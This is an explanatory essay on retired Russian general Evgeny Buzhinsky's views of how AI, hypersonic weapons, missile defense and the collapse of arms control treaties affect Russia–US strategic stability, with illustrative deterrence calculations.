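# Evgeny Buzhinsky on AI, new weapons technologies and Russia–US strategic stability

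## Who is Evgeny Buzhinsky, and what does he mean by strategic stability?

Evgeny Buzhinsky (born 1950) is a retired Russian lieutenant general who spent the later part of his military career on arms control treaties and has written and spoken about them since. English-language sources also spell his surname Buzhinskiy; in Russian it is Бужинский. In a January 2021 paper, he listed artificial intelligence among the problems for Russia–US strategic stability, along with hypersonic and precision weapons, cyber tools, missile defense and space systems. Strategic stability is a relationship between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces, or its ability to command them, before the opponent can use them.

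Very little of Buzhinsky's writing is about AI. Most of his argument concerns missiles and treaties, which are also his areas of experience.

### Career

Buzhinsky joined the Soviet armed forces in 1968, graduated from the Military Institute of Foreign Languages in 1974 and served as a General Staff officer from 1976 to 1992, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He later headed the Defense Ministry's International Treaties Department until he retired in 2009. The Bulletin says he took that job in 2001, while PIR Center's *Evgeny Buzhinsky* gives 2002. The European Leadership Network, a London-based security policy group, lists the job both as the last of his posts of 1992–2002 and as a 2002 appointment, so he may already have been running the department when he also became deputy head of the ministry's Main Directorate of International Military Cooperation that year. He headed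 the department when the US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and he retired a year before the signing of New START, the last treaty to limit Russian and American strategic nuclear weapons.

After leaving the army he joined PIR Center, a Moscow institute that works on nuclear nonproliferation, and he has chaired its executive board since 2014. He was also deputy chief executive of the Vega Radio Engineering Corporation until 2018. His career as a staff officer and treaty specialist gives him authority on what Russian negotiators have wanted and why, but less on whether a given technology will work. PIR Center's *Buzhinskiy, Evgeny P* lists the START treaty, missile defense and the military use of outer space among his fields of expertise, but not AI.

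He still holds several posts. PIR Center's *Evgeny Buzhinskiy celebrates his 76th birthday* (2026) lists him as vice-president of the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank; head of a center for political-military research at Moscow State University; and professor at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), in its Institute for Advanced Strategic Studies. A Moscow radio report from October 2026, Говорит Москва's *Военный эксперт МГУ объяснил необходимость нестратегического ядерного оружия в России* (2026), calls him a Moscow State University expert in its headline and places him in a different HSE unit, a center for research on national security. The two descriptions are compatible, since PIR Center's *Evgeny Buzhinskiy celebrates his 75th birthday* (2025) lists both HSE units.

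None of these posts makes him a government spokesman, but he is not a detached observer either. In early December 2026 he told the television host Vladimir Solovyov that Russia should drop its restraint in Ukraine and settle the war by spring at the latest, as Илюхин (2026), in *Бужинский заявил, что нельзя затягивать украинский конфликт до 2029 года*, reported. His 2021 paper calls restraint "absolutely rational", even when only one side practices it. (There he meant peacetime conduct between nuclear powers, such as bomber patrols near an opponent's borders, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other.)

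### The 1990 definition

The United States and the Soviet Union first formally agreed on a concept of strategic stability in June 1990, when Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev were in the final stage of negotiating START I, a treaty to reduce both countries' long-range nuclear arms. They defined stability in terms of removing the incentives for either side to strike first. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Preserving Strategic Stability Amid U.S.-Russian Confrontation* (2019), Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general who once headed a Defense Ministry research institute, finds at least three requirements in this concept: neither side's defenses should be able to undermine the other's retaliation, each missile should carry fewer warheads, and the weapons should be hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

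The requirement about warheads per missile is the least obvious, so a hypothetical example may help. Each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 enemy missiles with 20 of its own and have 80 left. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker can fire all 100 but destroy only 50, leaving it with none against the other side's remaining 50. The number of missiles is the same in both cases, but striking first gives an advantage only when each missile carries ten warheads.

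Missiles survive an attack mostly by being hidden or mobile. Dvorkin writes that under START I, Moscow raised the share of its intercontinental missiles on road or rail launchers, and the United States committed to emphasizing missiles on submarines, which are even harder to find.

Buzhinsky never defines strategic stability in his 2021 paper, but his usage fits the 1990 sense. He warns of a technology that would let an adversary "preemptively negate or largely degrade" a nuclear deterrent, which would create the incentive to strike first that Bush and Gorbachev wanted to remove. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Russian Academy of Sciences institute whose paper appeared alongside his, uses this sense explicitly and asks both governments to reaffirm the absence of drivers for a first strike as a principle. Buzhinsky adds, or at least emphasizes more, the idea that the most basic job of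 arms control is to make each side predictable to the other. On that view, a relationship can deteriorate because each government knows less about what the other has and intends, even while both arsenals remain able to survive an attack.

### Why a secure second strike deters

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The argument that it keeps the peace has four steps.

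1. A leader who is thinking of striking first has to estimate how many of the opponent's weapons would survive and come back.
2. If the survivors could still destroy the attacker's country, striking first gains nothing. Dmitri Trenin, a former director of the Carnegie Moscow Center, puts it this way in *Surviving in a Deregulated Strategic World*: the party that fired first "would assuredly die second".
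3. The defender can make the same calculation, and so has no need to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons.
4. The reasoning also holds with the roles reversed, so neither side gains by going first and neither has much reason to expect that the other will.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. A vulnerable arsenal endangers its owner's enemies as well as its owner, because a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to use them quickly.

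How secure is secure enough? A simple product gives a feel for it. Let N be the number of warheads before the attack, s the fraction that survives, c the fraction of survivors that receives a launch order, and p the fraction of those that gets past the attacker's defenses. The retaliation that arrives is then

R = N × s × c × p.

If a country has 1,500 warheads, of which 20% survive, 90% of those receive their orders and 80% of those get through (again, invented figures), R is 216, which would be a catastrophe for any country. If only 1% survive, R falls to about 11. Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them can make R small even when the others are high, so a large arsenal is no help if nobody can send it an order. Each of Buzhinsky's concerns about technology involves one of these fractions: better detection of submarines would lower s, attacks on command satellites would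 lower c, and missile defense would lower p.

How large R must be is a judgment about people, and it may not need to be large. Trenin argues that North Korea deters the United States just by leaving Washington unsure that it could destroy or intercept every missile. If he is right, even severely degrading a force the size of Russia's would not by itself make an attack attractive.

Trenin and Dvorkin disagree about how Russia secures its second strike. Trenin writes that a country does so by launching its missiles once it has certified warning of a massive attack, before the incoming warheads land. Dvorkin considers this posture, known as launch on warning, unnecessary for Russia and dangerous for everyone. He argues that most of Russia's mobile missiles would survive any initial American strike, so Moscow could wait and retaliate afterwards, whereas launch on warning leaves a head of state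 minutes to decide based on sensor data that may be wrong. Dvorkin's approach is clearly safer, but it works only as long as mobile launchers and submarines stay hard to find. Buzhinsky questions that assumption in one of his few remarks about AI.

### Three treaties

Three agreements come up throughout Buzhinsky's writing, and each protected a different part of this arrangement.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 severely limited both countries' defenses against long-range missiles. These limits bear on p in the product above, because if neither side can block retaliation, neither can hope to get away with striking first. Trenin (2020) recounts in *Stability Amid Strategic Deregulation* that Moscow long regarded the treaty as a cornerstone of strategic stability. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

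The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Its main benefit for Moscow was more time to respond to an attack. According to Dvorkin, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the American Pershing II missiles that the treaty eliminated took eight to ten minutes to reach their targets. They were also accurate enough to threaten the hardened command sites in Moscow from which Soviet leaders would have ordered a response. The treaty ended in 2019.

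New START, which the two presidents signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed up to eighteen inspections a year and required 42 kinds of notification about the state and movement of the weapons. These measures provided the predictability that Buzhinsky prizes. The treaty did not limit non-strategic nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind also called tactical. It was due to expire on February 5, 2021, but the two governments extended it to February 2026, when it expired with no successor.

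### The 2021 paper and what it contains on AI

Buzhinsky wrote his central text on these questions just before that extension. "U.S.-Russia arms control: where we are and where we are going" is a four-page paper in *Future of arms control* (2021), by Buzhinskiy and Stefanovich, an issue of PIR Center's occasional paper series. He wrote it for seminars on reducing nuclear risks that PIR Center held with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in November and December 2020. At the time, Joe Biden had won the US election but had not yet taken office, and Buzhinsky saw "a good chance" that New START would survive.

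It is a discussion paper with no calculations or new data. Both of its footnotes cite Trenin's 2020 article, one for the argument that future agreements will be enormously hard to verify and the other for the closing passage on restraint and transparency. Buzhinsky therefore shares these positions with Trenin, and the two men are not independent sources for them.

He names AI in two sentences, neither with a footnote. In one, he lists AI among disruptive technologies that could undermine command, communications, intelligence and critical infrastructure. In the other, he writes that breakthroughs in AI and sensors could threaten the survivability of nuclear-armed submarines. He hedges both claims and introduces the list by stressing how uncertain the effects are. He does not explain how an AI system would find a submarine or disrupt a command network, give any dates, or discuss handing any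 part of a launch decision to a machine. Much of the list was already familiar, since Dvorkin had noted in 2019 that the Russian defense establishment had been voicing concern for years about precision, hypersonic, cyber, robotic and space weapons. AI is one of the few items Buzhinsky adds.

A brief search of Russian and English web pages and Russian news found no other statement of his on AI. He gives interviews to Russian radio and television, so he may well have made a passing remark about it. In the October 2026 radio interview, he discussed the stalled talks on a new nuclear treaty and described Russia's non-strategic weapons as a means of regional deterrence, as he had in 2021. The old paper still seems to be a fair guide to his views, at least on treaties.

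Some of the work on AI associated with Buzhinsky was done by people around him. PIR Center has published studies on lethal autonomous weapons and on AI in early warning and nuclear control, but these come from a program led by his colleague Vadim Kozyulin, who describes it in PIR Center's *PIR-25*. An earlier PIR Center–CSIS seminar, in December 2019, covered the impact of AI on strategic stability. Buzhinsky gave a presentation there, but PIR Center's published account (2019) does not include its topic. The joint project's paper on AI is by Margaret Kosal of Georgia Tech, in Zwack and Kosal (2020), *Strategic (In)security*. Kosal calls the effect of AI on strategic stability "speculative" and offers her examples as illustrations, not predictions.

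He was also one of four retired Russian generals who met four American counterparts online in 2020 and 2021 to discuss subjects including emerging technologies. *U.S.-Russia Military-to-Military Dialogue* (Ivanov, Stepanova and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the discussions. Nataliya Stepanova wrote the overview and takes sole responsibility for how it frames the ideas, while Dvorkin wrote the annex on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Vladimir Ivanov, who directed the project, writes that the participants roughly agreed on most issues, but he lists the regulation of new warfare technologies among the exceptions.

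## How could AI and other new technologies weaken a nuclear deterrent?

Buzhinsky's argument about technology takes up two paragraphs of his contribution to Buzhinskiy and Stefanovich. With one missing step supplied, it goes like this:

1. New technologies are changing how much each side can see, how fast and accurately its weapons strike, and how well its forces survive.
2. Some of these changes could let a country disable or badly degrade an opponent's nuclear deterrent before the opponent uses it.
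3. Governments that believe this will act on it in a crisis.
4. Breakthroughs therefore make "big and rapid leaps" in the escalation of a conflict more likely.

In step 2, Buzhinsky's worry is how quickly an existing confrontation between two countries could get worse. He doesn't expect any country to "wake up" one day and decide to destroy a rival's deterrent, because a failed attempt could bring nuclear retaliation. This claim is more modest and more plausible than a prediction of surprise attack.

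*Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), from HCSS, a research center in The Hague, describes two ways the missing step 3 could work. One is the pressure, described above, to use vulnerable weapons before losing them. The other is that a government may read an opponent's interest in these technologies as preparation for a first strike and respond in kind, even if the opponent has no such plan. Stefanovich argues more concretely that a country will come under heavy pressure to plan on striking first once fast, precise missiles are close enough to hit its nuclear weapons or command posts.

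In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, Chyba (2020) proposes judging a technology by how quickly it advances and spreads, how it affects deterrence and defense, and whether it directly affects decisions in a crisis. Buzhinsky addresses deterrence and briefly touches on crisis decisions, but doesn't discuss the pace of change. He gives two examples of effects on deterrence and defense, an attack on satellites and a hunt for submarines.

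### Satellites and the order to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order or withhold a launch. Buzhinsky writes that new technologies, "digital or otherwise", could be used against the space platforms it depends on. *New Domains and Nuclear Weapons Systems*, from Japan's defense research institute NIDS, explains that the United States uses satellites both to detect ballistic missiles early and to communicate with its nuclear forces. Blinding the warning satellites would leave the victim less time to react, and cutting communications could keep a launch order from reaching surviving missile crews, which the fraction c in the retaliation formula above accounts for.

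American officials had the same worry. Ford was a senior arms control official at the State Department when he wrote *Strategic Stability and the Global Race for Technology Leadership* (2020). He argued that even the largest arsenal might lose most of its value if cyber, space and precision attacks cut its owner's command links. He also called any account of how these technologies affect deterrence speculative, and most of his paper is about China. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, had already connected vulnerable command networks to instability in a crisis.

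However, an attack on satellites leaves the victim's missiles intact, so it disarms the victim only if nothing else can carry the launch order. Governments have worked hard to build backups. The Soviet Union's was a system called Perimeter. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, by most accounts, Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack and look for a response from the General Staff. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. Experts disagree about how the system functioned and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. Such a backup makes attacking the leadership or its satellites much less useful, but it does so by loosening the leadership's control over the weapons, which is dangerous in itself.

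The United States is considering a different answer, which is more satellites. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes the head of the US Space Force asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command ran through 400 of them. This seems like a good defense against an enemy who shoots at satellites one at a time, but a weaker one against a nuclear explosion in orbit, which could damage many at once. *Is America ready for a nuclear explosion in space?* (Harrison and Garretson, 2026) reports that the US military recently war-gamed such an attack, and that the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee warned in February 2024 that Russia could put a nuclear device into orbit. Buzhinsky describes the threat in general terms, while these American accounts attribute it partly to Russia.

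Cyberattacks could also weaken a nuclear deterrent. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) describes the American command network's move from analog to digital equipment, which offers more speed and resilience but also opens "unprecedented vulnerabilities" in the cyber, space and electronic domains. The paper still recommends using AI in the modernized network. NSI (2021), an American research company, judged the US deterrent robust against rivals' hypersonic missiles, but thought that AI-enabled cyberattacks, or AI combined with advanced sensors and drones, could make American retaliation slower and weaker. Buzhinsky lists both hypersonic weapons and AI without ranking them. If NSI is right, AI is the more serious threat, at least for the United States.

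### Finding submarines

Buzhinsky's other example is the use of AI and better sensors to find missile submarines. He does not explain how this would work, but other writers do. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so searchers have to rely mainly on sound and other faint traces, which are easy to miss in a noisy ocean. Sensors would collect these traces, and AI would pick out the pattern and combine reports from many places quickly enough for someone to act on them.

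Horowitz gives the example of sensors placed in advance at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which could warn when a submarine passes. AI could also help decide where to search and how to keep tracking a submarine once found. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort, set out to build ocean datasets and train algorithms to track better than people can. Gottemoeller (2021), the chief American negotiator of New START, worries in *The Standstill Conundrum* that such technologies could have "a profound impact" on retaliatory forces. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, extend the concern to mobile missile launchers and bombers, although they think the same technologies could also help these forces survive.

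The best objection is that AI solves only part of the problem of finding submarines. Horowitz points out that underwater drones would have to be quiet and stay out for a long time, but they are small and have little power. Communication under water is also difficult, so a drone that hears a submarine may not be able to report it in time. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors, and building those would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics that better algorithms alone would not provide. Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI and these related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

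Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines*, a trade-press article based on a September 2025 newspaper report, describes an AI detection system designed by a team at a Chinese helicopter research institute. In the team's simulations, a submarine's survival rate in a conflict could fall to 5%. This is evidence that Chinese engineers are working on the problem and think they can solve it, but it's much weaker evidence about real submarines, because a simulation includes only the noise, weather and evasive tactics its designers chose. No one has shown a system that can follow a whole fleet of missile submarines across an ocean.

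### Why one breakthrough could matter more than eight lucky shots

How good would detection have to be? Suppose that a country has eight missile submarines at sea and an attacker needs to destroy all of them. (The numbers are invented, and I leave out land-based missiles and bombers, which the attacker would also have to deal with.)

If the attacker has a 50% chance of destroying each submarine, and each attempt is independent, the chance of destroying all eight is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If the chance against each is 90%, the chance of destroying all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. So even if the attacker could expect to sink seven of the eight, at least one would more likely than not survive, and a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

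The 0.4% chance of losing all eight submarines depends heavily on the assumption that each one's survival is independent of the others'. That assumption is reasonable when submarines get caught through bad luck, such as a noisy pump or an enemy vessel that happens to be nearby. But a new sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same design in similar waters. In the extreme case, there is a 50% chance that the sensor exposes the whole fleet and a 50% chance that it exposes nothing. Each submarine still has a 50% chance of surviving, but the chance of losing all eight rises from 0.4% to 50%. In a milder case, the sensor again has a 50% chance of working, and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each submarine if it works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each submarine's overall chance of surviving is still 50%, but the chance of losing all eight is about 22%.

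The best argument for taking Buzhinsky's brief sentence about submarines seriously is that adding submarines gives a fleet little protection against a flaw they all share, even though it protects well against chance losses.

The same correlation should also worry the attacker. If the sensor fails, it may miss every submarine at once, leaving them all able to retaliate against the attacker's cities. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Nikita Lalwani asked whether a president would accept without question that an AI system knew where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president probably would not. An attacker could gain some confidence by quietly following submarines for months in peacetime, but it could not rehearse destroying them all at the same moment.

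### Precision strike and missile defense together

Submarines are only part of Russia's deterrent, and Russian officials have worried more openly about its land-based missiles. Buzhinsky says a future treaty would have to address concerns about missile defense, space-based weapons and "prompt global strike," an American concept for hitting distant targets quickly with conventional weapons. He links prompt global strike to strategic non-nuclear weapons, which are conventional weapons able to destroy targets, such as missile silos, that once seemed to require a nuclear weapon.

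The paper doesn't explain how these would work together, but the fear is that precise conventional missiles would destroy most of Russia's nuclear missiles on the ground. American defenses would then intercept the few that Russia managed to launch.

A first strike and a missile defense together threaten a deterrent more than either does alone. In a made-up example, a defense can stop 40 warheads. If Russia launched an intact force of 1,500, 1,460 would get through. If a first strike had already reduced that force to 50, only 10 would. Anyone who argues that the deterrent is safe because no shield could stop a full Russian attack therefore also has to show that a first strike couldn't leave so few weapons.

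American writers have imagined the same thing happening to the United States. In a scenario from Defense One (2021), Russia or China blinds US nuclear command with cyberattacks, destroys missile sites with hypersonic weapons, hunts submarines with underwater drones, and uses missile defenses to "mop up" any missiles fired in retaliation. According to the article, no country has such a capability yet.

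Dvorkin, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, disputes the Russian argument on both missile defense and precision strikes. He argues that a dense missile defense system could stop a single missile or a few with simple countermeasures, but not a retaliatory strike involving hundreds of warheads. Russia has also built missiles specifically to get past defenses. He cites calculations by three Russian military experts, who found that the United States could not strike even one position of Russia's missile forces in the European part of the country simultaneously with cruise missiles. Conventional warheads do far less damage to a hardened silo than nuclear ones, so the attack would need an enormous number of missiles, and Russia could interfere with their guidance. The several hundred targets are also spread across a huge territory. Preparations would take a long time and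 be hard to hide, so Russia could put its nuclear forces on high alert. He expects hypersonic weapons to change little, because they are expensive and the United States will probably buy only limited quantities.

Dvorkin's case is strong, and it is more persuasive because he is a retired Russian general with no obvious reason to play down American threats. Two parts of it may have aged since 2019. First, he dismissed space-based missile defense as beyond the technology of the time, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) argues that the steep fall in launch costs has made it more feasible than ever. Greater feasibility does not mean that such a system could stop hundreds of warheads, however, and the institute notes that adversaries are experimenting with ways to defeat it.

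Buzhinsky also assumes that Russia's mobile missiles would stay hard to find. Drones and AI could in principle track them in near real time. Horowitz objects that knowing where a launcher is at one moment isn't enough, because it will have moved by the time the information reaches a weapon and the weapon flies there. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 10 km of its last known position after 15 minutes, an area of roughly 314 square kilometers. After 5 minutes the area is about 35 square kilometers. Cutting the delay to a third cuts the area to a ninth, so faster missiles and faster data processing help an attacker more together than their separate effects suggest. This supports Buzhinsky's decision to list speed and situational awareness together. It doesn't make the whole scenario plausible, since the attacker would have to succeed against nearly every launcher at once while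 Russia was trying to hide them.

### Can fear do the damage without a breakthrough?

Most of these objections are that the technology won't work well enough. The best reply on Buzhinsky's behalf is that it may weaken deterrence even if it doesn't. A government decides how to protect its missiles based on what it believes an opponent can do, and it has strong reasons to assume the worst. Horowitz argues that fear of faster, AI-driven conventional war could push countries toward launch on warning, or toward pre-delegation, in which leaders authorize lower-level commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. In his view, perception affects how states behave here more than reality does. According to NSI (2025), technology affects stability through both real and perceived advantages, as well as through uncertainty and effects on communication between states.

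In a 2023 article comparing American and Russian discourse, Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto argue that the impact of AI on strategic stability "is what states make of it", a phrase from the article's title. On this view, whether AI is destabilizing depends on how each government perceives it, so the same system could alarm one government but not another.

The reply works, but it creates a problem for Buzhinsky. If belief alone can cause dangerous behavior, overstating a threat can help create the danger. Dvorkin urged both governments to stop exaggerating the effects of new technology for much the same reason. Buzhinsky's hedged wording carries less of this risk than Moscow's official claims about disarming strikes, but readers can easily take a list of threats without probabilities as more alarming than he intended.

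Fear could also affect how a government uses AI in its own command system, a subject that Buzhinsky leaves out. Early warning is the most discussed case. An algorithm could look for the signature of a missile launch, but its developers would have to train it on simulated data because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks, and this might make its errors hard to predict. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which used no machine learning, reported an American attack that wasn't happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. A future officer might trust a false alarm from an AI system. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when valid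 indicators contradicted it.

There is also a good case that AI could reduce these dangers. Faster recognition of a launch, or of a false alarm, would give leaders more time to think. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand its risks better. Militaries also want their systems to work and dislike giving up control of them. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new system more than its performance justifies. Later they may trust it too little and miss false alarms that it would have caught.

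As of 2026, Horowitz thinks it is too early to judge the question empirically, because militaries have barely begun to add AI to their nuclear systems. He notes that the United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, but he does not list Russia.

He predicts that countries confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI than insecure ones. He suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers could come from its belief that its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States. If he is right, a Russian government that came to believe its submarines were easy to find would have a reason to automate more of its nuclear forces, even if the submarines were still safe.

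## What kind of arms race does he expect after the INF Treaty?

Buzhinsky expected governments that feared for their deterrents to build new weapons as well. In his contribution to Buzhinskiy and Stefanovich, he wrote that the collapse of the ABM and INF treaties had "unleashed old arms racing dynamics and generated new ones". If the rest of the arms control system collapsed too, he thought many countries might enter an uncontrolled race in strategic, intermediate-range and tactical weapons, both nuclear and conventional, as well as missile defenses, cyber weapons and lasers.

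He then predicted more specifically that the race would be qualitative, because there is "no need to again store thousands of nuclear warheads". He doesn't define "qualitative", but he probably means that countries would compete more over what a weapon can do (how fast it flies, how precisely it hits, whether a defense can stop it) than over how many they own.

The first part of this forecast was close to the official Russian line. In March 2019 the Russian Foreign Ministry warned that "a multilateral arms race may start simultaneously in several regions" if the INF Treaty collapsed (The Washington Times, 2019). The claim about quality is more his own and easier to test.

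### How the INF Treaty ended

Buzhinsky wrote in January 2021 that only a few months earlier he had been "absolutely sure" that nuclear arms control was finished after the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty. His very short account of the treaty's end does not mention the Russian missile that American officials gave as their reason for leaving.

That missile is the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The United States accused Russia of testing, possessing and fielding it in violation of the INF Treaty, which had eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. Riddle's *a farewell to arms control* dates the first reports of deployment to early 2017, when there were two battalions with eight launchers in total. Europe Diplomatic Magazine reports that each launcher carries six missiles and that fewer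 than a hundred missiles had been produced by December 2018, which would be about enough for four battalions.

Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 it put the missile on public display, and the chief of its missile and artillery forces said that the 9M729 had a stronger warhead and better guidance but not a prohibited range. The display did little to settle the dispute, because people can't determine a missile's range by looking at it. The war in Ukraine may have provided better evidence. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukrainian targets and that, according to a Ukrainian official, one had flown more than 1,200 km. If that figure is right, the missile's range is more than twice the treaty's 500 km threshold.

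Russian officials countered that the United States could use its anti-missile launchers in Eastern Europe to fire offensive missiles, as Eurasia Review's *US Confirms Pullout From INF Treaty* recounts. The launchers in Romania are of the same family as the ones that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from American warships. American officials replied that the land-based version lacked the equipment to fire them. Russia also complained about American attack drones. Evgeny Miasnikov, a colleague of Buzhinsky's, argued in PIR Center's *From Russia’s standpoint, what are the consequences of the US withdrawal* that technical experts from the two countries could have resolved all of these complaints, including the one about the Russian missile, if their leaders had wanted them to.

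President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. Both countries suspended it in early February 2019, and the United States formally withdrew on August 2. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, called the 9M729 the primary cause in *Moscow and Washington Are Heading Down a Very Risky Path* (2019). In *Statement from Daryl G. Kimball, executive director* (2019), Kimball agreed that Russia had broken the treaty but thought that leaving was a mistake because it would not remove any 9M729s.

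The American charge looks much stronger to me than the Russian one because it concerned a missile that Russia had built and deployed, while the Russian charge concerned what a launcher might be able to fire. But sixteen days after withdrawing, the United States tested a ground-launched Tomahawk from a launcher of the disputed family, which made the Russian complaint harder to dismiss. Buzhinsky's phrase "U.S. withdrawal" correctly identifies who left but omits the reason. Izvestia (2025), a Russian newspaper commentary, also omits it when listing the INF Treaty among several agreements the United States abandoned.

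Russia then offered a moratorium under which it would not deploy ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges in a region unless American ones appeared there first. NATO governments rejected the offer, saying Russia had already deployed the 9M729. PIR Center's *Assessing Development of New Types of Conventional Weapons* (2024) still treated the idea as a possible first step toward keeping land-based hypersonic missiles out of Europe. In August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

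### From missile defense to a nuclear-powered torpedo

The "old dynamics" in Buzhinsky's forecast are easiest to see in the contest between missiles and missile defenses. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, writes that the United States' development of missile defenses without limits prompted Russia to develop new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, and that American officials then cited the Russian weapons to justify their own nuclear programs.

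Three of the systems that Vladimir Putin presented in March 2018 show how the first link works. Most missile defenses rely on a ballistic warhead coasting along a predictable arc, so that an interceptor can fly to where the warhead will be. Each of the Russian systems avoids that arc in a different way.

- **Avangard** is a glide vehicle. A large ballistic missile lifts it and releases it, after which it glides through the upper atmosphere and can turn on the way.
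- **Burevestnik** is a cruise missile with a small nuclear reactor for an engine. In principle it can fly low for thousands of miles and approach from a direction that no radar is watching.
- **Poseidon** is a nuclear-powered underwater drone, or very large torpedo, which missile defenses can't touch at all.

In terms of the retaliation formula, all three are meant to raise p, the fraction of surviving warheads that gets past the defenses.

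Starchak (2026), in *Russia’s Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, traces Russia's new weapons to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. When the United States announced the withdrawal in 2001, Putin warned that Russia would develop non-ballistic nuclear delivery systems. A second motive was the growing American arsenal of precise conventional missiles, which added to the fear of a first strike backed by missile defense. Russia could not afford to match those missiles one for one, so it revived Soviet ideas for nuclear-powered weapons. By 2018 it had dropped a rail-mobile missile and another intercontinental missile, the Rubezh, which freed money for systems that no treaty covered.

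Starchak also notes that many experts in both countries thought American defenses could not significantly weaken Russia's deterrent, then or later. This means Russia was reacting to a forecast of what the defenses might become. Stefanovich's starting point for the chain is also a choice. American officials would start it with the missiles of states like North Korea, which they used to justify leaving the ABM Treaty.

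The chain of reactions has continued. In January 2025 Trump ordered a national missile defense, later named Golden Dome, to protect against attacks from major powers as well as smaller ones. Igor Korotchenko, who edits a Russian defense magazine, told Vesti (2026), a state news outlet, that Burevestnik is an answer to Golden Dome because it flies at relatively low altitude, while the American system is mainly meant to intercept missiles from low orbit. A month later, an American columnist called for the United States to build its own Burevestnik, which Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government's newspaper, reported with evident pleasure. One column is weak evidence of a coming weapons program, but Starchak writes that American experts are also discussing nuclear-powered underwater drones and a return to nuclear testing, and that Trump has supported many of their proposals.

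Burevestnik and Poseidon are better suited to retaliation than to a surprise attack on missile silos, because they are slow. Russia's chief of the General Staff said that Burevestnik covered 14,000 km in about 15 hours in its October 2025 test, or roughly 930 km/h, about the speed of an airliner. An opponent that spotted the missile would have hours to respond. If Russia trusts its ability to retaliate, it has less reason to fire early. The harm is more likely to come from unpredictability. For example, Russian diplomats say that no agreement obliges Russia to announce Poseidon tests, and Starchak thinks this could keep the United States on constant alert.

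### What hypersonic weapons change

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way to the target. Ballistic missiles have been as fast for decades, and usually faster. According to PIR Center's 2024 analysis, a hypersonic weapon takes longer to arrive than a ballistic missile in most scenarios because air resistance slows it.

What changes is when a radar on the ground first sees the weapon. The Earth's curve hides anything low and far away. An object at altitude h comes into view at a distance of about

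d = √(2Rh),

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. A ballistic warhead 1,000 km up is visible from about 3,600 km away, and at 7 km per second it needs about eight and a half minutes to cover that distance. A glider 50 km up comes into view at only about 800 km. Even at a much slower 3 km per second, it arrives in about four and a half minutes. So the slower weapon gives the radar operators roughly half as much time. (The figures are illustrative, and satellites that detect the heat of a launch reduce the difference, provided that they are working and their owner trusts them.)

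The target also becomes harder to predict. Early tracking of a ballistic warhead shows approximately where it will land, but a glider can turn, so it might be heading for a port or a missile base. The type of warhead may also be unclear. PIR Center notes that Russia and China build some hypersonic systems that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, whereas the United States describes its own as purely conventional. Officials who don't know the target or the type of warhead may plan for the worst case.

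Distance probably affects warning time more than hypersonic technology does. A missile launched from a neighboring country gives little warning whether it glides or not, as with the Pershing II. The end of the INF Treaty may therefore have shortened warning times more than hypersonic weapons have.

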